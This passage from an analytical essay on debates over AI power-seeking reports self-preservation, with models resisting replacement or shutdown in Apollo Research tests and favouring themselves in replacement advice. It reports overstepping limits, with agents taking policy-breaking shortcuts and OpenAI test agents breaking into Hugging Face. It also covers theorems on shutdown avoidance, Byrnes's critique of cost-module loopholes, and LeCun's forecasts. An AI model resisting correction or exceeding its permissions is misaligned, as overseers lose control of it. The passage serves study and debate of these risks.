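But Facebook's software had no way to resist the correction. Russell's robot would have a reason to resist, because it would fetch less coffee if somebody rewrote its objective, just as it would if somebody switched it off. LeCun's safeguards mostly assume that people can still change the machine after something goes wrong. He thought changing a machine would be much easier than reforming humans, since engineers can modify its objective directly. If an AI became clever enough to foil them, he suggested, they could build an equally powerful AI to set its objective. He likened this to a generative adversarial network, in which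 one neural network learns to judge another's output.

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, was not so sure. He said that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing only one kind of output. He thought this research problem might well have a solution, and that it was not too early to start working on it.

LeCun also claimed that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody founded fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity, yet they maximized profit, foresaw global warming decades ago, and in practice defeated people who tried to restrain them. LeCun had cited corporations as superhuman entities that people control through laws. He admitted that this control sometimes fails, and called such failures a more immediate existential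 threat than AI.

Bengio summarized the dispute as a question of whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they write and what they want. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, whereas Russell would not accept even a 0.1 percent risk of extinction. LeCun then listed four things they might agree on: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, objectives must be updatable, people must update them when bad effects emerge, and there should be an easy way to train small changes through interaction, much as parents teach children. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten everyone and had an objective that was both bad and impossible to change. In his last comment, Bengio said that as agents grow more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave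 people less time to correct them.

LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. He said that no AI system in 2019 was autonomous and that, until somebody had the beginnings of a design, "we are arguing about the sex of angels." The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quoted a similar complaint from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who compared such worries to people in the fourteenth century worrying about traffic accidents. The comparison was fair for the robots of the time, which had trouble with doorknobs, but it is much less convincing now that companies sell AI agents. LeCun later proposed an architecture for autonomous machines with safeguards in their objectives.

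### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell did not think people could work out the right objective in advance and install it. He preferred a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, had already worked out how such a machine would treat its off switch.

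The robot in their game has three options. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is the plan's value to the human, which the human knows more about than the robot does.

Suppose the robot plans to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the owner will be glad, which is worth 10, and a 20 percent chance that the papers are precious, which is worth minus 20. Acting at once is worth 8 minus 4, or 4 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner chooses correctly, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an average of 8. The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the owner presses it only when doing so prevents a loss.

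Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever it considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

But people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 8 minus 12e, so the robot is better off acting alone once the owner errs more than a third of the time. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the papers are rubbish, it stops waiting for any owner who errs more than about 2 percent of the time. This may be desirable in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine that is confidently wrong would also override competent adults. In the reworked model of *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*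 (2025), the robot also defers less when it is too certain of what an irrational human wants.

Engineers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless, and the loss grows with the number of possible actions. The model also assumes that the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

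The game partly supports LeCun, since it describes a machine that accepts correction because people designed it to. Russell objected to the ordinary way of designing AI, which gives the machine a fixed objective that it treats as certain. Adding safeguard terms to a fixed objective does not remove that certainty.

### What the theorems prove

Russell's coffee robot has one goal, which he chose. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) considered all possible goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cited Zador and LeCun's article for the view that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines like humans, and set out to show that a tendency to seek power can arise without any human-like instinct.

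They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state of the world s is (1 − γ)/γ times the average of V*(s) − R(s) over every reward function under consideration. V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from s onward, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and γ measures how much the agent cares about the future. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward that comes after s, and the fraction keeps the total finite.

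Turner and colleagues' argument works by swapping rewards between states. If an agent could remain forever in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, there are 24 ways to assign the states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best by staying on. With a thousand such states, shutdown would come first in only one assignment in a thousand. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost waits to the left, most reward functions favor going right, including many unrelated to the game's score, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes and a dead player only one.

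They acknowledged that their theorems cover only agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe, whereas trained systems rarely choose perfectly. They also noted that designers try to pick good reward functions rather than random ones, and that they had not yet shown formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to many decision-makers that do not choose perfectly.

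The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the remaining gap is large. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims: that power would help an agent with almost any goal, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The first claim does not establish the third without further assumptions about what else the agent values.

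He also objects to counting states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the same count, most reward functions would now favor going there, so the danger would be easy to fix. If the reply is that an intelligent agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

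AI safety researchers have tried to connect the counting argument to training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and showed that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects that real systems generalize. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never saw one in training. He adds that a shutdown request gives the agent evidence that something is about to go wrong.

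These are strong objections to using the theorems as forecasts. They are weaker against the coffee example, which doesn't rely on counting and needs only one agent that cares too little about anything besides its goal. Thorstad doubts that anyone will build such an agent because, he argues, language models understand human values well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. But a model's answer to a question is only weak evidence of how it would act during a task.

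### What models did in tests

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize, told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had shown it did not want to be shut down. When researchers told it that they were going to replace it, he said, it took steps to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examined the transcripts of such a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. The researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an email saying that the company no longer shared that goal and was therefore about to replace the chatbot.

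Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that a person who goes to fetch you a coffee does not first try to accumulate all the world's resources. She is right about people, but people care about many things besides coffee. The researchers had in effect set Russell's penalty to zero by telling the chatbot that nothing else mattered. Their test shows what a model may do under such an instruction, but provides little evidence of how it behaves without one.

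Some studies in 2025 found that models often interfered with a shutdown during simple math tasks, but follow-up work traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to avoid both ambiguous instructions and dramatic prompts by using ordinary office work. Each of its seven tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which in most versions broke a stated policy. In one task, an agent faced a budget shortfall and could take another team's credits without approval. The study ran ten models through eight versions of each task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs.

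The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The different versions of the tasks are more revealing than the total:

| Change to the task | Effect on how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | From 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210 |
| The policy permits the shortcut | Up 6.2 percentage points |
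| The policy is vague | Up 4.8 points |
| The shortcut is permitted but no longer useful | Down 7.6 points, compared with permitted and useful |
| The task is critically important | No change |

This is roughly the pattern one would expect from the coffee example. While the official procedure works, an agent loses almost nothing by following it, so making the task more important gives the agent no new reason to cheat. When the procedure stops working, obeying the policy means failing the task. Clear rules act like the penalty, and vague rules weaken it. Even with the official route blocked, though, the models stayed within policy in 173 of 210 runs, and most of them accepted failure most of the time. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

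The models tested by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues sometimes overrode people when doing so was useful for the task. Russell had predicted this behavior, though he never predicted a lust for power. LeCun could point out that the researchers found no direct evidence of models planning against their users, and that in most of the cases they reviewed, the model had tried the official route first. The researchers warn that their tasks were short and had no live users, and that the rates are not estimates of risk in actual use.

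A different kind of test found much higher rates of bias. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with identical scores both times. A model showed the bias if, both times, it recommended the system whose role it was playing. Thirteen models did this in more than 40 percent of 1,000 scenarios. The rates ran from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, and they were highest where the two systems scored almost the same. Letting a model reason for longer usually reduced the bias.

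The test measures advice, so it cannot show that any of these models would act to prevent its replacement. Perhaps the models' advice just favored whichever side the researchers had assigned them. Even that would be a problem for the evolutionary argument, because language models learn from text by people, who did evolve a survival instinct, and can reproduce its effects without having gone through natural selection. Mitchell, who doubts that AI wants anything, warned that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.

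In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for both loss of control and self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of disaster. Three of the six authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants limits on AI, so they had no obvious motive to play down the danger. The team also noted that studies with striking results attract more attention and were probably overrepresented in the sample.

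None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use, so the complaint about contrived scenarios is largely fair. But an artificial test can also miss behavior that would appear outside the laboratory. Nobody scripted the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers will ever have fully realistic tests for the most dangerous abilities, because running such tests would be irresponsible.

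## LeCun's technical case, 2022 to 2026

LeCun had no design to show Stuart Russell when they argued in 2019 about whether machines would seek power. He published one in 2022 in a position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". In the abstract, which the user Benzon posted on LessWrong, he proposes a way to construct "autonomous intelligent agents" that predict the world and plan over several time scales.

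Since then he has argued that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. He has also argued that the machines that do reach it will be controllable, because their designers will build obedience into them. His argument against LLMs concerns when superintelligence arrives and doesn't address how it would behave.

### What he thinks LLMs lack

LeCun complained in July 2025 that reports of him calling LLMs a "dead end" were "a bit of a fake news". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he meant that they were a dead end for anyone who wants human-level AI. He uses LLMs himself and expects future systems to keep them for turning thoughts into language.

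LeCun argues that intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, and planning, and that LLMs lack all four. At Davos in January 2025 he said that LLMs were "not capable of any of this" and compared attempts to add the missing abilities to bolting on warts, according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. By July he was making the much weaker claim that LLMs could not do these things "to the extent that we'd like", which could also be said of most people.

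One of his reasons is that people think longer about hard questions, but an LLM asked for a yes or no does the same amount of work whether the question is trivial or profound. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token passes through the same number of layers in the network.

The obvious remedy is to let the model write out its working before it answers, since a thousand tokens of working bring roughly a thousand times the computation of one. Current models do this, and Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) lists multistep reasoning, reinforcement learning and external tools among the additions that have greatly extended what LLMs can do. LeCun considers the method primitive. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with Google's James Manyika, he said that a machine should search for answers among abstract representations, as he thinks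 people do, and not among strings of words. He may be right, but his objection is then that LLMs reason inefficiently, and an inefficient method can still succeed if companies spend enough on it.

His more fundamental argument is that the physical world is harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun has worked on video prediction for almost 20 years, and he found that a network trained to predict every detail learns little of use, because it cannot predict details that haven't appeared yet, such as the texture of a carpet or the faces in an audience. Yet most of the data comes through sight. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in as much information through vision as the largest LLMs get from all the public text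 on the internet. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still making this comparison in Paris a year later.

The comparison doesn't account for how much of the data is useful, and most of what reaches a child's eye is repetitive. People born blind also grow up intelligent. LeCun could answer that they have touch, hearing and a body to experiment with. Still, his comparison can show at most that children have a rich source of information that LLMs lack. It doesn't settle which abilities a machine can acquire in some other way.

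### How errors add up

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is a line of algebra. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, supposed that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If we treat tokens as words, an answer of n words is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each word has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 100-word answer has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and a 500-word answer has a 0.7 percent chance. LeCun concluded that LLMs of this kind were "doomed" and that the flaw was "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

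The algebra is correct, but LeCun needs e to stay high for the conclusion to follow. The chance of a correct answer changes a great deal as e falls:

| Error rate per word | 100 words | 500 words | 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Cutting a model's error rate by 90 percent lets it write ten times as much with the same reliability. As LeCun says, answers become unreliable beyond some length at any fixed error rate, but developers can keep increasing that length by lowering the error rate.

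He also assumes that an answer never recovers from a wrong turn. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong corrects itself with probability r at each word. In the long run, wrong turns and corrections must balance, so the share of words on track multiplied by e equals the share off track multiplied by r. The share on track is therefore r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is 0.2/0.21, or about 95 percent, and it stays there however long the answer gets. If the model almost never corrects itself, with r = 0.001, the share drops to 9 percent. Whether LLMs can write long, correct answers thus depends mostly on how often they correct their own errors, which researchers have to measure.

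A model that is on track 95 percent of the time can still be wrong. It can correct a false step in a calculation, but an AI agent that has emailed a contract to the wrong person can't take it back. For mistakes like that, r is zero and LeCun's original formula applies. At one irreversible mistake per thousand steps, an agent has a 61 percent chance of completing 500 steps without one. His argument is therefore better as a warning about agents than as a claim about the limits of what LLMs can work out.

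Checking finished answers is another way around the formula. Suppose a model has only the 0.7 percent chance of writing a correct 500-word proof, but a computer can reliably tell a correct proof from a faulty one. If the model makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is better than 95 percent. LeCun described this method to Manyika and noted that people can run programs and check proofs, whereas most other answers need a human judge. This partly explains why LLMs did things in mathematics and software that he had not expected.

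The formula also applies to LeCun's own machines. A world model that predicts one step ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next, will accumulate errors in the same way. He has two remedies. The machine carries out only the first action or so of its plan, observes the result and plans again, which is a form of correction. It also plans long journeys in a few large steps. In his slides, somebody in an office at New York University who wants to be in Paris first plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to get down to the street and hail a taxi. Both remedies are sensible, but an LLM can do something similar by writing an outline and checking each part. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, nonetheless repeated that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with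 prediction length", without discussing correction.

### A machine that minimizes its discomfort

The design LeCun proposed in 2022 has six parts:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- **The world model** predicts the states that a possible series of actions would lead to.
- **The cost module** gives each state a number, which LeCun calls "discomfort".
- **The actor** looks for the series of actions with the lowest total cost.
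- **Short-term memory** stores states and their costs.
- **The configurator** adjusts the other parts to the task at hand.

The cost module has two components. The intrinsic cost stands in for pain, hunger and other innate drives, and engineers fix it permanently so that the machine cannot drift toward bad behavior. The critic learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost, so that the machine can avoid trouble in advance. In his 2023 slides LeCun added a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from doing what it was asked, and "guardrail" objectives, which nobody can alter and which apply at every step of a plan.

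Suppose a robot has to carry hot tea across a room where a toddler is playing. The straight route takes 2 seconds and the detour takes 5. The task objective gives a penalty of 1 per second, and a guardrail adds 50 for bringing hot liquid within a toddler's reach. The robot uses its world model to predict the outcome of each route, and it takes the detour because the total penalty is 5 rather than 52. LeCun complains that almost none of today's agents can do this. "In fact, it might be dangerous," he said of acting without predicting the consequences, in a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

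This is why LeCun describes such a machine as safe by construction. An LLM gets its objective from a prompt, and how it interprets the prompt depends on its training. LeCun's machine can only pursue its objective within its guardrails. But that makes it much more like Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is, and the guardrails are the same thing as the penalties in that example. The machine's safety therefore depends on whether they cover the right things. In July 2025 LeCun conceded that how to design or train them was "not a solved problem", although he thought it was feasible.

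He has made more progress on the world model. His solution to the problem of unpredictable detail is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of a JEPA, the encoder, turns what the system observes into an abstract representation, and another part predicts the representation of what comes next. LeCun compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring where each molecule is. The main difficulty in training is "collapse", in which the encoder gives the same output for everything. This makes prediction trivial but useless, so researchers add terms to the training objective that force the encoder to retain information.

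Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it controlled robot arms in laboratories where it had not trained and completed 65 to 80 percent of its tasks of picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. In October 2026 LeCun and four colleagues presented a hierarchy of such models, in which each level's predictions become the goals of the level below, as in the example of the trip to Paris.

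The approach still has gaps. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the basic idea but found current models brittle. In November LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku proved that a world model trained only on what happened lacks the information to determine what would have happened otherwise. If an unknown current pushes a boat off course, for example, the model can't predict where another heading would have taken it in the same current, however much data it has. Estimating the unknown factor from the observed outcome fixed most of this in four physics simulators, raising the share of variation the model explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent, Infobae reports. These are real advances in prediction, but better prediction can also help a machine pursue a bad objective more effectively.

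### What goes in the cost module

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on making brain-like AI safe, has written the most detailed criticism of the design. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) agreed with LeCun about a good deal, including that advanced AI may well look like this. He asked what code should go in the intrinsic cost module, because LeCun had described the module in only a few sentences.

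Byrnes began with the drives LeCun had suggested, which were hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that minimizes hunger has a reason to make sure that people can't withhold electricity from it. It might charm them into recharging it, or find a way to recharge itself without permission. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons to gain control. Byrnes argued that deleting all three drives wouldn't be enough, because a machine probably needs curiosity to learn, and because an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell also creates a reason to gain control. Treating the machine well wouldn't be enough either. People are good colleagues despite hunger and pain because they also have kindness and a respect for norms, and sociopaths who lack these do not become kind when others treat them kindly.

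LeCun also considered kindness, suggesting that the machine might find it rewarding to be near people, receive their praise and see their joy, and unpleasant to see their pain. Byrnes tried to turn this into something engineers could build. In his design, the robot records video, and people score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" Engineers then train a network to predict the scores, freeze it, and install it in the cost module.

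If the robot strapped people into beds and kept them on a heroin drip, and they thanked it deliriously, the frozen network might give the scene the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and score it as free of pain. Byrnes argued that nothing in the design gives us a strong reason to think the robot wouldn't do this, though he didn't claim that it certainly would.

A planner tends to find freak cases because it compares a huge number of possibilities and picks the one with the lowest cost. This weakens a possible defence, that the heroin ward is a freak case engineers would rule out. Suppose the cost module judges 9,999 plans in 10,000 correctly, but gives the remaining one a cost so low that it beats every correctly judged plan. A planner that considers 1,000 plans has about a 10 percent chance of finding such an error. One that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and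 will then choose it. The better planner is therefore more dangerous, even though the module is equally accurate in both cases.

Byrnes found two places where this can happen. The frozen network may be wrong about scenes unlike those that people scored, and the critic may be wrong about plans unlike any the machine has tried. An AI that can invent new technology will have many such plans to choose from.

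One reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's abstract representations rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the first problem but would make the scoring harder, since people would have to judge internal signals they can't read. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its signals would change while the frozen module continued to respond to them as before.

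In LeCun's defense, his paper was a sketch, and every part of it needed more work. Byrnes anticipated this defense and wrote that if somebody proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, nobody would treat whether it cared about people as a detail to settle later. He accepted that kindness is possible in principle, since most human brains produce it, and he guessed that the mechanism behind it might take hundreds or a few thousand lines of pseudocode. Nobody knows what those lines are, and Byrnes worried that they might work only in a creature that grows up with a human body among other people.

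LeCun answers, as he does about jet engines, that engineers will learn as they go, and he expects them to practice first on machines at the level of a rat or a cat. His slides recommended "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems", meaning closed test environments. Forlini reported that in October 2026 he blamed badly designed sandboxes for that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents. Practice with weaker machines would surely help, but by Byrnes's reasoning, a cost module that works in a cat-level machine could still have errors that a more capable machine would find.

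### Leventov's repairs

Roman Leventov, who had commented on Byrnes's draft, thought that engineers might be able to fix the design. In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov (2023) proposed adding an "Altruism Controller" that would keep statistics on how much each plan was favoured for helping people and how much for gaining power, resources or information. Selfish reasons would be normal when a robot was deciding how to move its arm efficiently, but suspicious in its plan for the whole day. If a plan was unusually selfish for that kind of situation, the controller would make the machine replan at a higher level.

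To address the loopholes, Leventov suggested adding more critics, each trained to judge whether a plan respects a discipline such as ethics, game theory or the philosophy of science. A plan to make everyone happy with heroin might score well on happiness but fail on ethics. In comments on Byrnes's essay, he added that the upper levels of the world model should change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people could keep up with how the machine reasons.

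Leventov acknowledged several weaknesses. The controller could fail, or the machine could tamper with it. People disagree about ethics, and he wasn't sure that a network could learn disciplines like ethics from examples. The project might also need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Byrnes replied that he still wouldn't know what code to write even if one person settled every disagreement about ethics and science.

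The controller seems useful as an alarm. It would catch a machine that openly plans to gain power for its own sake, but it might miss the heroin ward, because the machine would score that plan as overwhelmingly kind. Extra critics would help if they each made different mistakes, but if they all learned from similar examples, a planner might find a plan that they all misjudge.

### Human intelligence as a special case

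In a February 2026 paper, LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that AGI is a poor goal for the field because human intelligence, its usual model, is not general. Evolution, they say, made people good at what helped them survive, and people don't notice their own blind spots. People consider Magnus Carlsen a great chess player only because they compare him with other people, even though a cheap computer program beats him. Many animals can find their way by echo, which most humans can't do.

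They say a definition should be consistent and should describe a goal that people could achieve and measure progress toward. In their view, most definitions of AGI fail. They argue that a machine that does everything humans can do is not general, since humans aren't, and that the "no free lunch" theorems rule out a machine that can do literally anything. These theorems imply that no learning method beats all others on average across all possible problems.

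Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They propose measuring SAI by how fast it learns. Elsewhere they limit the comparison to important tasks, and they don't say who decides which tasks are useful or important.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already rejected the premise in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general", meaning that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, not that they are best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

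That reply is true but proves less than it seems to. There are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits, for turning ten yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists that a learner could only memorize. Nobody needs them, so it hardly matters that people can't learn them. Hassabis has the stronger argument if "general" means able to learn most of what is worth learning. People can learn to do algebra and fly aircraft even if none of their ancestors did either.

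The machine that LeCun and his co-authors propose to build matters more to the question of superintelligence than the dispute over the word. A machine that can learn to exceed humans at anything important would be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense, or could soon become one. It could learn to outdo people at persuasion, breaking into computers and designing other machines.

The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. This might also offer some reassurance, because a collection of narrow specialists could be easier to control than one mind that does everything. But SAI, as the paper defines it, is an agent that can become any of those specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general system could match a specialist if it developed specialized parts inside itself, which makes their prediction that specialists will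 win hard to test.

### His forecasts and the results

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said that no car could yet drive itself everywhere without human help, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old or a cat.

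In his 2023 slides, LeCun listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs were not good for, along with using tools such as search engines and calculators. That was a fair description of the models of the time, but his forecast that only a major redesign could fix their errors looks wrong for mathematics. He could reply that a model that has practiced reasoning by trial and error, and that checks many attempts, is no longer a pure LLM. He told Manyika something like this, and in July 2025 he said that whatever reaches human-level intelligence, "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore." But if every successful addition turns an LLM into something else, no result could count against his forecast.

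To his credit, he had acknowledged the change before the Riemann proof. According to 박, he told reporters in Seoul in October that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In 2023 he had written that LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and "are not controllable". He has evidently given up part of that claim, although at Davos in 2025 he pointed out that users can get around such fine-tuning with carefully chosen prompts.

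LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up much better. His examples of driving and household robots were already in the 2023 slides, and they were still valid in November 2026. One person replied that the 17-year-old in the driving example had been in training for 17 years. That is almost LeCun's own argument, that a teenager needs only 20 hours to learn to drive because she has spent years learning how the world works. Another person replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. This narrows LeCun's claim, since those cars do drive without human help in some places.

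The deadlines for most of his other forecasts have not passed. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that a new kind of AI architecture would emerge within three to five years and that nobody "in their right mind" would then use today's systems as the central component, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). At the VivaTech fair in June 2026, he ruled out a "country of geniuses in a data center next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

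| Forecast or claim | Made | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs will stay poor at mathematics and tools without a major redesign | July 2023 | Failed, unless training models to reason counts as a major redesign |
| Nobody can make LLMs non-toxic or controllable | July 2023 | Partly withdrawn by LeCun |
| The methods behind LLMs will not produce a robot with a cat's grasp of the physical world | January 2025 | Held so far |
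| A new architecture will displace LLMs as the central component | January 2025 | Open until 2028 to 2030 |
| No good path to human-level AI for at least five years | July 2025 | Open until mid-2030 |
| At the very best, a convincing path within five years | April 2026 | Open until April 2031 |
| No country of geniuses in a data center next year | June 2026 | Open until the end of 2027 |

The forecasts about a path to human-level AI may be hard to settle even then, because people disagree about what a good path is. Many researchers at the large AI companies think they are on one now. LeCun's earliest date also became about nine months later between July 2025 and April 2026, so it was no closer than before. But he has never claimed that human-level AI must be far away. In 2023 he said only "Years to decades", and in an undated interview, Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he thought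 it might come within the decade "if we are lucky".

LeCun's opponents have made riskier predictions about timing. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two (Fortune, 2026). The first prediction looks likely to fail. The second looks much more plausible now because of the Riemann proof, though that is a result in only one field.

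In their paper with LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues say that we should judge AI by how fast it learns, not by a list of human skills. LeCun's reply to Musk is consistent with this. Although he mentioned driving and housework, he was complaining about how slowly machines learn them. By the paper's measure, a car that has billions of hours of data and still can't drive everywhere is far behind a teenager.

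How reassuring this is depends on which skills a superintelligence would need to be dangerous. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Much of AI research now consists of mathematics and software development, the two fields where LeCun says AI already does more than replay what people know. He can answer that the next advance needs new concepts, which people will have to supply. He told Manyika that AI would be "a tool for a long time", with scientists directing it as a professor directs a doctoral student. He may be right, but the inability of robots to match a cat is weak evidence for this, because a cat's skills are different from those used in AI research.

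## Accelerationism becomes a movement, 2022 and 2023

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began with anonymous Twitter users who drew on physics to reach a policy similar to the one LeCun had reached by thinking about how engineers design machines. One of them, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement in May 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people replied asking what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja sighed that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword.

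Jezos described the movement's origins in a March 2023 conversation with Marc Andreessen, which diyhpl.us transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said he had worked in physics, opened anonymous accounts, and met "bayeslord" in audio chats about the meaning of life. They bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. That December, Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

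### The argument from thermodynamics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter behaves when energy flows through it. They take this work to mean that matter tends toward forms that are good at capturing free energy (energy that can do work) and turning it into entropy, which is roughly waste heat and disorder. Living things do this and make copies that do it too. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. Companies and states extend the search beyond single minds, and markets move resources to whichever organizations use them best. Jezos and bayeslord therefore call capitalism itself "a form of intelligence". They conclude that people should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".

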